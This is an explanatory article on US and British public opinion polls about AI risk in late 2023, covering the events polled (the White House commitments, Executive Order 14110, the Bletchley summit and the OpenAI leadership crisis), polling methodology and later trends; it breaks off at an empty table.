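# Public opinion polling on AI risk, July to December 2023

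## The events of late 2023 and how the polls were made

Pollsters in the United States and Britain began asking regularly about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) during 2023. Their questions covered job losses, fraud, faked video and the possibility that AI could end human life. In the second half of the year, governments and AI companies took their first major public steps to address such risks, and pollsters asked the public about those steps. Some pollsters repeated a question at intervals, some ran a single poll after a piece of news, and campaign groups paid for polls on policies they already favoured. The results can look contradictory. For example, support among Americans for a pause in AI development ranged from 51% to 69% across three polls within a fortnight in April 2023. Much of the disagreement between polls comes from differences in who answered and the exact questions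 asked.

### What the public had heard by the summer

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of January 2023, 60% of American adults had heard of it or similar products, according to the Monmouth University Poll (2023). Two short public documents then gave pollsters ready-made material for their questions. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk was among the signers.

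The other document, usually called the extinction statement, was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Because the pause letter called for a specific action with an obvious downside, while the extinction statement proposed no policy, a respondent could consistently endorse the statement and reject the pause.

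Worry was already common before the summer. In January Monmouth asked 805 adults by telephone how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. General pessimism had not grown, as 41% expected AI to do more harm than good to society, compared with 42% in 2015. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May. According to the Inquirer's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), 61% saw a risk to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Quinnipiac University polled 1,819 adults from 18 to 22 May, and The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that 54% expected AI to be a danger to humanity and 31% expected a benefit. The three majorities are similar in size, but the questions differed. Monmouth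 asked about worry, Reuters/Ipsos about a possible risk, and Quinnipiac about whether AI would be a danger or a benefit. All three polls finished before the extinction statement appeared.

### Four events, July to November

On 21 July President Joe Biden hosted seven companies at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet, lists the eight promises they made. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made content, report publicly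 on what each system could and could not do, research harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The fact sheet contains no deadlines or penalties. Within days, Ipsos asked the public about the commitments.

Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies. Most of the order therefore concerned government agencies, but section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). These included models that might help non-experts make biological weapons or might evade human control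 by deception. Until the department chose other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Later that month, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

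The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, but does not use the word "extinction". The signatories agreed to study the risks together, develop national policies and meet again in 2024, but accepted no binding rules. Ministers also told the UK Parliament about a new AI Safety Institute to test models and an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

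Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and gave no further reason. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, moved to hire Altman on 20 November, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return and the board's resignation. *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (O'Brien, 2023) reported on 22 November that the two sides had agreed in principle late the night before, with a new board led by Bret Taylor. As background, O'Brien contrasted Altman's rapid commercial expansion with some board members' deep reservations about safety. The board had not cited safety, so people polled about the episode were judging a dispute whose cause remained undisclosed.

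### Who answers a poll

A probability panel is a standing group of respondents whom a pollster recruits by random sampling, usually of home addresses. One example is Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, for which nearly every US adult has a chance of selection, according to the center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Ipsos runs another, KnowledgePanel, which the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University used for a poll of 1,021 people in October 2023. Pollsters can also sample randomly without a panel. Monmouth drew most of its January sample by random dialling, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's interviewers still call random landline and mobile numbers, as they did for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

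An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer online surveys, often for small rewards. YouGov, one of the most frequent pollsters on AI, largely uses this method. It is cheap, and a pollster can question a thousand people within a day or two of an announcement. But because members select themselves, pollsters cannot calculate any person's chance of being included.

Pollsters then weight the answers to make the sample match the population. If half the respondents have a university degree but only a third of adults do, each graduate's answer counts as two-thirds of a response and each non-graduate's as one and a third. Monmouth weighted by region, age, education, gender and race. Change Research also weighted by type of place and 2020 presidential vote in its *Nationwide Survey* (2023), an online poll for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of large technology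 companies.

Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that a pollster measures. People who fill in online surveys as a hobby may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, education and politics, which could bias a poll about AI. Researchers compare opt-in and probability panels by asking questions whose answers are already known from official statistics or high-quality government surveys. In a comparison that Pew published in September 2023, the average error of the opt-in samples was roughly twice that of the probability panels, and it was especially large for young and Hispanic adults. This is a reason to distrust small differences in an opt-in poll, and subgroup figures even more. Opt-in results can still be accurate, and the error may be larger or smaller for opinions about AI, which can't be checked in the same way because no official record exists of how worried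 people are.

The population sampled also matters. Pew and Monmouth sample all adults, while many political pollsters and the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, sample registered voters, who are older on average. In Monmouth's January poll, worry that AI could threaten human existence rose with age, from 46% among adults under 35 to 61% among those aged 55 and over. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was 76% among adults under 35 and just under half among those aged 35 and over. A sample that leans older would therefore probably show more fear and less support for an agency.

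### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone is likely to move a percentage. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p give some answer, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation the percentage would have across many samples of the same size. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of those samples. Pollsters normally quote the margin at p = 0.5, where it is widest.

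In October 2023 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,132 registered voters, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,132), or about 2.9 percentage points. The stated margin was 3.8 points because the poll was weighted, and counting some answers more than others increases random error. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the variance must have been about (3.8/2.9)², or 1.7, times as large. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 665 people.

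Not every pollster makes this adjustment, so stated margins are hard to compare.

| Poll | Respondents | Plain formula (points) | Stated margin (points) | Implied rise in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, January 2023 | 805 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 times |
| Quinnipiac, May 2023, in The Hill | 1,819 | 2.3 | 2.3 | none |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, October 2023 | 1,021 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 times |
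| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 times |

Quinnipiac's May 2023 margin of error matches the formula for a simple random sample, which suggests that it didn't account for weighting. By 2026 Quinnipiac was including the effect of weighting, which partly explains why its stated margin was wider. Some of the difference between Monmouth's 5.7 points and Quinnipiac's 2.3 comes from how each pollster calculated its margin.

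The formula for a margin of error assumes that respondents were chosen at random, which is not the case in an opt-in panel. Ipsos therefore reports a "credibility interval", a similar-looking range based on a statistical model. The interval was 3.6 points for the 1,120 adults in Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023). Neither the margin of error nor the credibility interval includes errors caused by question wording or by who joins a panel.

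When two polls are compared, both contribute sampling error. The margin of error on the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Even if weighting reduced the precision of Monmouth's 2015 poll of 1,005 people as much as it did for the 2023 poll, the margin on the change would be under 8 points. The share of people worried about an existential threat from AI rose by 11 points, from 44% to 55%, which exceeds that margin.

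### The form of the question

Many polls on AI ask respondents whether they agree with a single statement. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or to save effort, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It inflates agreement with a statement and would also inflate agreement with its opposite. Two polls compared by AI Impacts may show this effect. In 2017, 50% of respondents to a Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but in a 2018 survey by the research centre GovAI the public placed AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks. The samples differed, so acquiescence need not be the whole explanation. Asking whether people "support" a statement instead of whether they "agree" with it does little to help. When the research group Rethink Priorities tested the extinction statement in June 2023, 59%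 agreed with it and 58% supported it.

A balanced question names both sides. For example, Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and it randomises the order of the first two answers. The question appears in Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023). Documents like this, known as toplines, give the exact wording and overall percentages, and a headline figure is difficult to interpret without them.

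In a forced-choice question, respondents must pick one of two statements, with no neutral or "don't know" option. Many people may prefer a neutral answer. When Monmouth offered "about equal amounts of harm and good" as an answer on AI's effect on society, 46% chose it, more than chose either side. Without that option, they would have had to pick a side, creating a majority where none existed. The handling of "don't know" has a similar but milder effect. Monmouth's interviewers recorded it only if people volunteered it, and almost nobody did on existential worry, whereas 17% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample were unsure.

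Some pollsters present arguments before asking their questions, and the three April polls on a six-month pause show how much this can affect results. YouGov found 69% in favour and 13% opposed after respondents had read a message supporting the pause. About a week later, its follow-up with modified questions found 58% in favour and 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities, which presented arguments for and against, found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. The polls used separate samples, so wording may not explain all of the 18-point spread in support, but public opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far in eleven days. Answer options can also contain arguments. In the Tech Oversight Project survey, 41% chose the option that Congress should lead on AI policy, which included the explanation that Congress represents the public interest.

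Many headline figures combine several points on a scale. Monmouth's 55% consists of 25% who were very worried and 30% who were somewhat worried; another 28% were "not too worried". A writer could instead report that 25% were very worried, or that 83% had at least some worry, if "not too worried" counts as a little. The 80% of Americans who were concerned about AI in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 is also a combined figure, and fewer than half of that group were very concerned.

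## Repeated questions: how far concern rose

Asking the same question again is one way around these difficulties. If a wording inflates concern, or a panel attracts people who are at ease with technology, the bias should be roughly the same each time, so polls can measure the change in concern accurately even if they get its level wrong. Pollsters call a question repeated in the same words a tracker. Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, has pointed out that good trackers on AI are scarce. For late 2023, the main American ones are Pew's question on AI in daily life and YouGov's on human extinction, and Britain has a few more.

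### AI in daily life

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 adults on its probability panel from 31 July to 6 August 2023, starting ten days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments. Asked about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", 52% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned and 36% felt both equally.

In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, 38% were more concerned than excited. The figure for November 2021 was 37%, but that comparison is slightly looser because Pew Research Center then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Concern barely moved in that year, then rose 14 points in under eight months. Over those months, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell by 5.

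Sampling error cannot explain a change of that size. The August margin of error was 1.4 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023). Even if the December margin had been twice as wide, the margin on the change would be √(1.4² + 2.8²), or about 3 points. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for refusals and dropouts at every stage, was only 3%. Such low participation could bias the measured level of concern, but it seems unlikely to have produced a sudden jump between two surveys of the same panel.

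Concern rose both among adults who had heard a lot about AI (by 16 points, to 47%) and among those who had heard a little (by 19 points, to 58%), so greater awareness of AI does not by itself explain the national increase. The share who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33% between the two surveys. That group was the less concerned of the two in December, so its growth alone would have lowered the national figure slightly.

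Unusually worried newcomers to the better-informed group can't explain all of its rise in concern, because they made up only roughly 7 in every 33 of its members by August. If nobody had left the group, the share of existing members who were more concerned than excited had stayed at 31%, and every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, the group's overall share would have reached about 46%, just short of the 47% that Pew found. Many people who already knew about AI must have changed their minds. The pause letter, the extinction statement and months of news about chatbots all fell between the two surveys, and Pew's data can't separate their effects.

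Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Among people aged 65 and over, 61% were more concerned than excited and 4% were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, the figures were 42% and 17%.

These results don't measure fear of catastrophe. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction or disaster, and it records whether people feel more concern or excitement, not how strongly they feel either. Someone who finds customer-service chatbots mildly annoying and someone who expects AI to kill everyone would give the same answer. Pew also asked whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt in eight specific areas, putting four to each half of the sample, and those answers were much less negative.

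| Area | Helps more | Hurts more | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding products and services online | 49% | 15% | 35% |
| Companies making safe cars and trucks | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Doctors providing quality care | 37% | 20% | 42% |
| People taking care of their health | 33% | 19% | 47% |
| Finding accurate information online | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Companies providing quality customer service | 28% | 34% | 37% |
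| Police maintaining public safety | 24% | 26% | 49% |
| Keeping personal information private | 10% | 53% | 37% |

More people saw help than harm in five of the eight areas, and privacy was the only one where a majority saw harm. "Not sure" was the most common answer in six. The question about daily life did not offer "not sure", so some people who chose "more concerned" may have felt a general unease without a settled view of what AI was doing. Graduates were more likely than others to think AI helped doctors (46% against 32%), but also more likely to think it hurt privacy (59% against 50%).

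### The end of the human race

In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked another 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%.

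That 3-point difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error, so it may not be a real fall. YouGov (2023) stated a margin of 2.7 points for a weighted sample of 2,000 in July, which is a fair guide to November's. Widening the April margin in the same proportion to allow for weighting gives about 0.8 points, so the margin on the change is √(2.7² + 0.8²), or 2.8 points. The comparison also uses four rounded percentages, so the unrounded difference could easily be 2 points or 4. These margins are only rough guides because YouGov's panel is opt-in. Concern about extinction was flat or slightly down, with no sign of a rise like the one Pew found.

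The share who were not at all concerned grew more clearly, from 17% to 23%. The combined share who were "not very" or not at all concerned rose from 40% to 47%. The surrounding questions may have affected these results. Before asking about concern in the April poll, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause, and the pause question quoted a warning of "profound risks".

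After criticism of that order, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the pause question to the end, and also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, which is some reassurance that the earlier figure was sound. But AI Impacts put the unconcerned at 47% in this poll, the same as in November. The apparent growth in outright unconcern could therefore come from the question's context and have little to do with seven months of news.

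In the second April poll, more people were also concerned about several other threats to humanity than about AI (46%). About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war, compared with 53% for pandemics and 52% for climate change. Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should logically also be concerned about humanity ending, so naming a cause seems to prompt some people to report a concern they would not otherwise have mentioned.

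In YouGov's April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, the reverse of the age pattern in Pew's survey. The difference in subject doesn't easily explain this, because worry about human existence rose with age in Monmouth's January poll. Opt-in panels are less reliable for young adults, which may explain part of the gap. Young adults in YouGov's poll were also markedly more concerned about asteroids and alien invasion, which suggests that part of the gap reflects how they answer questions of this kind. But they did not stand out on nuclear weapons or world war, so this can't explain all of it.

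YouGov had no reading from the days just before the OpenAI crisis, so its November figure can't show whether Altman's dismissal raised concern. Concern could have drifted down over the summer and then jumped after the dismissal. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, at the end of November, included questions about the crisis itself.

### August: effects on society and a pause

YouGov ran two further polls, each of 1,000 US citizens, between Pew's survey and the autumn's events. In the first, from 14 to 20 August, YouGov (2023) found that 20% expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or more positive, 37% expected them to be entirely or more negative, and 27% expected an equal mix. A week later, 15% answered positive and 40% negative. Opinion is unlikely to have soured within a week, so the gap helps indicate how much results vary from one poll to the next. In June, 29% had answered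 "positive" and 35% "negative", but the middle option was then "neither", so only the negative figures are roughly comparable. The negative share rose by 2 to 5 points over the summer, which is within the margin of error.

Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development was just as steady. In the second August poll, YouGov found 57% in favour, close to the 56% in June and the 58% in the second April poll. Strong support had grown from 30% in June to 36%, a borderline statistically significant rise. Some 78% wanted more regulation of AI, including 52% who wanted much more. These figures did not fall, as they probably would have if the White House commitments had reassured people that the matter was being dealt with.

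The same poll covered 15 possible harms. The largest share, 60%, were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (realistic faked video and audio), followed by political propaganda at 55% and the loss of privacy at 54%. Far fewer, 18% or 19%, were very concerned about extinction.

### Britain: a rise before the summit

YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the Bletchley Park summit, repeated questions from May and found that British opinion had barely changed. In the new poll, 35% were pessimistic about AI's impact, 35% were neutral and 16% were optimistic. When asked what came to mind first, 18% chose risks to humanity's survival, compared with 17% in May, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

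Only 14% of respondents believed that current and future UK governments could regulate AI effectively, and only 18% expected technology companies to develop it responsibly. Confidence in government differed little by party, at 17% among Conservative voters and 13% among Labour voters. Even among the people most optimistic about AI, 58% lacked that confidence. The results came out during summit week, so they are a baseline and show little about the summit's effect.

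A longer British series shows that the increase had come earlier. YouGov periodically asks people to choose up to three causes they think most likely to bring about human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7% did. YouGov (2023) found that the figure had reached 17% by about the start of June 2023, and that no other cause had gained. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead.

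Britons ranked AI higher than before among possible causes of human extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. The share who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose to 64%, from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016.

The British government has run its own annual tracker survey since 2021. It combines an online sample of 4,000 UK residents with telephone interviews of 200 people who have very little familiarity with digital technology, a group that online panels miss. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body that ran the survey, published the third wave in December 2023. In that wave, 95% of respondents had heard of AI, up from 89% in 2022, and 66% felt able to explain it at least partly, up from 56%.

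The centre highlighted practical worries. People feared that AI would displace jobs, weaken human creativity and problem-solving, and make society less fair, and they were more anxious than before about hacking and data theft. They also hoped for cheaper goods and better public services. When asked where careful management of AI mattered most, 29% named healthcare and 27% the military. The results fit YouGov's finding that AI made far more Britons think of jobs and society than of human survival.

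### What happened after 2023

In the United States, the rise in concern that Pew measured has lasted but not continued. Pew found 51% of respondents more concerned than excited in 2024, 50% in 2025, and 52% again in June 2026, with a margin of 1.8 points in the latest survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). Excitement has stayed at about one in ten. The total has held steady despite a large change by age, which Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* describes.

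| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Since August 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The 2026 sample was less than a third the size of the 2023 sample, so the age figures are less precise, but the rise among young adults is large and has continued through two further surveys. It has closed most of the age gap that Pew found in 2023.

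YouGov's series has been less steady. YouGov found 39% of respondents concerned about extinction in March 2024. The marketing publication MarketingProfs reported a YouGov figure of 36% for the turn of December that year. Concern then recovered (YouGov 2025), reaching 45% in the spring of 2026 (YouGov 2026).

| YouGov, United States | Concerned about extinction from AI | Expect negative effects on society |
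|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| June 2023 | – | 35% |
| August 2023 | – | 37%, then 40% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| Around December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of around 4 points, so a change between two of them needs to be more than 5 or 6 points to mean much. The fall to 36% and the later recovery were both larger than that. Fear of extinction was about as common in 2026 as in April 2023, after a dip in between. YouGov has no data from before ChatGPT, so its polls can't show whether this fear had already jumped by April 2023. Monmouth recorded a rise between 2015 and January 2023, which suggests that some of the increase came before then.

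Strong concern about particular harms has hardly changed either. Between August 2023 and spring 2026, the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 60% to 63% and the share very concerned about propaganda from 55% to 56%, while the share very concerned about privacy did not change. The share wanting more regulation was 75%, compared with 78%.

Expectations about work have changed more than Pew's balance of concern and excitement, which stayed almost level. In June 2023, 54% of Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and by spring 2026 64% thought so. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their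 day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew's balance may have stayed almost level because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 had no way to register that they had become more so.

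## One-off polls by pollsters and governments

Tracking polls rarely cover a particular announcement, because their questions predate it. Pollsters had to write new questions to find out what people thought of the White House commitments, the executive order or the Bletchley Park summit.

### The voluntary commitments

Ipsos polled 1,000 American adults from opt-in sources on 24 July, three days after the companies made their promises at the White House. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 32% were familiar with the news. The figure was 63% among people who had used an AI chatbot in the past month and 26% among everyone else.

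Most respondents were therefore judging promises they knew little about. All eight promises had majority support, from 64% for using AI on society's biggest challenges to 77% for security testing before release, which 14% opposed. As AI Impacts records them, none of the items mentioned a drawback. Ipsos also worded one item in a way that encouraged support, describing model weights as "the most important part of an AI system" when it asked about protecting them, and 72% were in favour.

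People were less sure that the companies would keep their commitments: 48% agreed that they trusted the companies to do so, and 42% disagreed. A larger share, 71%, agreed that Congress should turn the commitments into law, while 16% were against it.

### Why two Ipsos polls disagreed about trust

Ipsos published those figures on 26 July. The next day it published *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), in which 15% of Americans trusted the companies and 83% did not. For this second release, Ipsos had interviewed 1,023 adults on its probability panel earlier, from 16 to 18 June. Sampling error can't explain the 33-point gap between the two releases, as the combined margin is about 6 points. An April poll on the same panel, Ipsos' *Tech and Society Survey* (2023), gave a third result.

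| Ipsos poll | Panel | Question | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 April | Probability | How much do you trust AI companies to act carefully and with the public's well-being in mind? | 23% "a great deal" or "somewhat" | 36% "a little", 39% "not at all" |
| 16–18 June | Probability | Do you trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly? | 15% | 83% |
| 24 July | Opt-in | Do you agree that you trust these companies to keep their commitment to develop AI responsibly? | 48% | 42% |

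The differences in wording would favour a higher figure in July. In June people judged how the companies behaved in general, while in July they judged whether the companies would keep specific promises, most of which they had just said they liked. Someone could expect Google to run the tests it had publicly promised and still not trust it with the technology. People were also asked in July whether they agreed with a statement, a format that encourages agreement.

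The April result also shows how much the answer options matter. Trust could be anywhere from 23% to 59%, depending on how the 36% who trusted the companies "a little" are counted. Ipsos reported the June answers only as trusting or not trusting. Unless opinion had shifted since April, most of the "a little" group must have ended up on the distrusting side.

The number of AI users in the July sample, which came from an opt-in panel, can't explain why trust was higher than in June. In July 67% of recent AI users trusted the companies, so a sample with too many of them would have inflated trust, but Ipsos weighted the sample so that its share of AI users, 15%, matched a survey on the probability panel. Since trust was 48% in the whole sample, it must have been about 45% among the other 85%, which is still three times the June figure. Members of opt-in panels might be more trusting in some other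 way that Ipsos didn't measure.

A question that Ipsos asked on both panels gives a rough idea of how much panel and date together could affect answers. In April, 36% of the probability panel thought AI would fundamentally change American society, compared with 51% of the opt-in sample in July. Ipsos reported this as a 15-point rise, but some of it may be a difference between the panels. Even if panel and date accounted for all 15 points and shifted answers about trust by as much, more than half of the 33-point gap in trust would remain.

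The companies made their promises between the two polls, which could have raised trust, but this news is unlikely to explain the 33-point change. Only 32% of the July sample were familiar with the promises, so even if all of them had switched from distrust to trust, the change would have fallen just short of 33 points. The difference in wording is probably the main cause, though confirming that would take an experiment that gave each version to a random half of one sample. In August, Ipsos reviewed the two polls together in *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* and wrote that Americans did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly, which fits the June result much better than the July one.

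In the June poll, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, including 88% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Yet a month later, 71% wanted Congress to legislate. People can want a law while doubting the government that would enforce it, but the July question also offered no alternative. When Ipsos made people choose in April, 53% said it was up to companies to make sure AI was accurate and harmless, and 44% said it was up to the government to set rules and limit the risks. In the same poll, 75% saw unchecked development as a bigger risk than regulation that let other countries get ahead, so the preference for company responsibility doesn't show that people were relaxed about AI.

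### Losing control of AI

From 10 to 13 August, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,203 American adults online for the news site Axios. It asked whether there was a threshold in AI's evolution "after which humans cannot take back control". According to AI Impacts, 21% answered "yes, definitely" and 44% "yes, probably", while 22% said "probably not" and 13% "definitely not".

These answers add up to 100%, so the question apparently had no "don't know" option. The four answers to the same poll's question about general concern over AI add up to only 88%, which suggests that about one in eight people were unsure when they could say so. Many of the 44% who said "probably" may therefore have been guessing.

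Axios (2023) also reported the answers as an expectation that humans would lose control, but people can believe that a point of no return exists without expecting to reach it. The follow-up question partly supports Axios's reading, since 54% of those who said yes, or about 35% of all adults, thought it would happen within five years. Yet only 31% of adults were very concerned about the development of AI. Taken literally, the answers mean that some people expected humanity to lose control of AI by 2028 and were only somewhat worried about it. It seems more likely that many had something milder in mind, or had not thought about the matter before Morning Consult asked.

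Views on regulation were also less settled than the Ipsos figures suggest. One in three respondents said AI could not be regulated effectively, and 26% said a new federal agency was the best option. When Monmouth asked about an agency on its own in January, 55% were in favour.

Morning Consult ran another poll for Axios from 27 to 29 October, finishing the day before Biden issued the executive order. According to Axios' *Poll* (2023), 69% of respondents were concerned about AI, but regulating it ranked 11th of 15 priorities, below avoiding a government shutdown, health care and immigration. Only 27% called it a top priority. Axios published the results on 7 November, a week after the order, so readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to it.

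### The executive order

Ipsos polled 1,120 adults online on 7 and 8 November, after the order. The toplines from Ipsos (2023) cover ten policies from the order, whose wording is slightly shortened here.

| Policy | Support | Strongly support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and tests for safe, secure AI | 76% | 50% | 12% |
| Standards for detecting AI-made content | 73% | 42% | 12% |
| Bipartisan data privacy legislation | 73% | 46% | 13% |
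| Guidance to stop algorithms discriminating | 71% | 40% | 13% |
| Working with other nations on safe AI | 71% | 34% | 15% |
| Reducing harm to workers | 69% | 37% | 13% |
| Best practices for AI in criminal justice | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Responsible use of AI in healthcare | 59% | 27% | 23% |
| Making it easier for skilled immigrants to stay | 54% | 19% | 28% |
| More federal funding for AI research | 48% | 19% | 36% |

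Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the safety standards. More federal research funding, the item that most obviously involved spending public money, had the support of 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. In April, 62% of respondents had supported "funding research into AI and its uses", a question that didn't mention the federal government or an increase. Opinion may have changed in the six months between the two questions, but the added words probably explain much of the difference.

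The title of Ipsos' article goes further than its question did. Ipsos introduced the list as "proposed policy initiatives around AI" and named neither Biden nor the order, which let people judge the policies without reacting to the president. But this means the results measure support for ten ideas, not approval of the order, and some of the ideas were phrased so that few would object (the privacy item promised to protect "all Americans, especially kids"). The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, polled voters on the order and found 69% support.

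They also don't show how many people knew that the order existed. In the same poll, Ipsos asked how familiar people were with six recent news stories, including the election of a new Speaker of the House (55% were familiar) and the release of a final Beatles song (36%), but the order was not one of the six. Ipsos did track familiarity with AI in general, which was 67% on 24 and 25 October and 68% two weeks later. The order and the British summit both fell between those readings and had no visible effect on the figure, though it is a blunt measure of attention to them because most people already knew what AI was.

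### Britain before the summit

The best British evidence on extinction from this period comes from Ipsos' UK probability panel, which provides tablets to households that are not online. Ipsos questioned 5,098 people aged 16 and over from 14 to 20 September. In *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), 19% thought it likely that AI would lead to the extinction of the human race, 54% thought it unlikely, 18% said neither likely nor unlikely, and 9% did not know.

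Ipsos asked Britons how likely extinction from AI was, whereas YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about it. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the gap between Ipsos's 19% and YouGov's 43% to 46% doesn't show that Britons were less concerned. People over 65 called extinction unlikely more often than others did, which fits the age pattern in YouGov's American poll. The 25% who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, including 4% who said they knew a lot, were more likely both to call extinction likely and to call it unlikely.

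On regulation, 60% thought the UK government was doing too little, 13% the right amount and 3% too much. The share who said "too little" was 64% for governments working together internationally and 57% for technology companies. Almost a quarter did not know whether the UK government was doing enough, which is unsurprising given that three-quarters of the sample knew little or nothing about AI.

Three other British surveys asked whether AI was good or bad on balance. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the official statistics agency, questioned 12,511 adults in Great Britain between 26 July and 1 October. YouGov and the polling company Savanta both published their results in the week of the summit. Savanta had questioned 2,060 people for the political news site PoliticsHome.

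| Survey | Choice | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|
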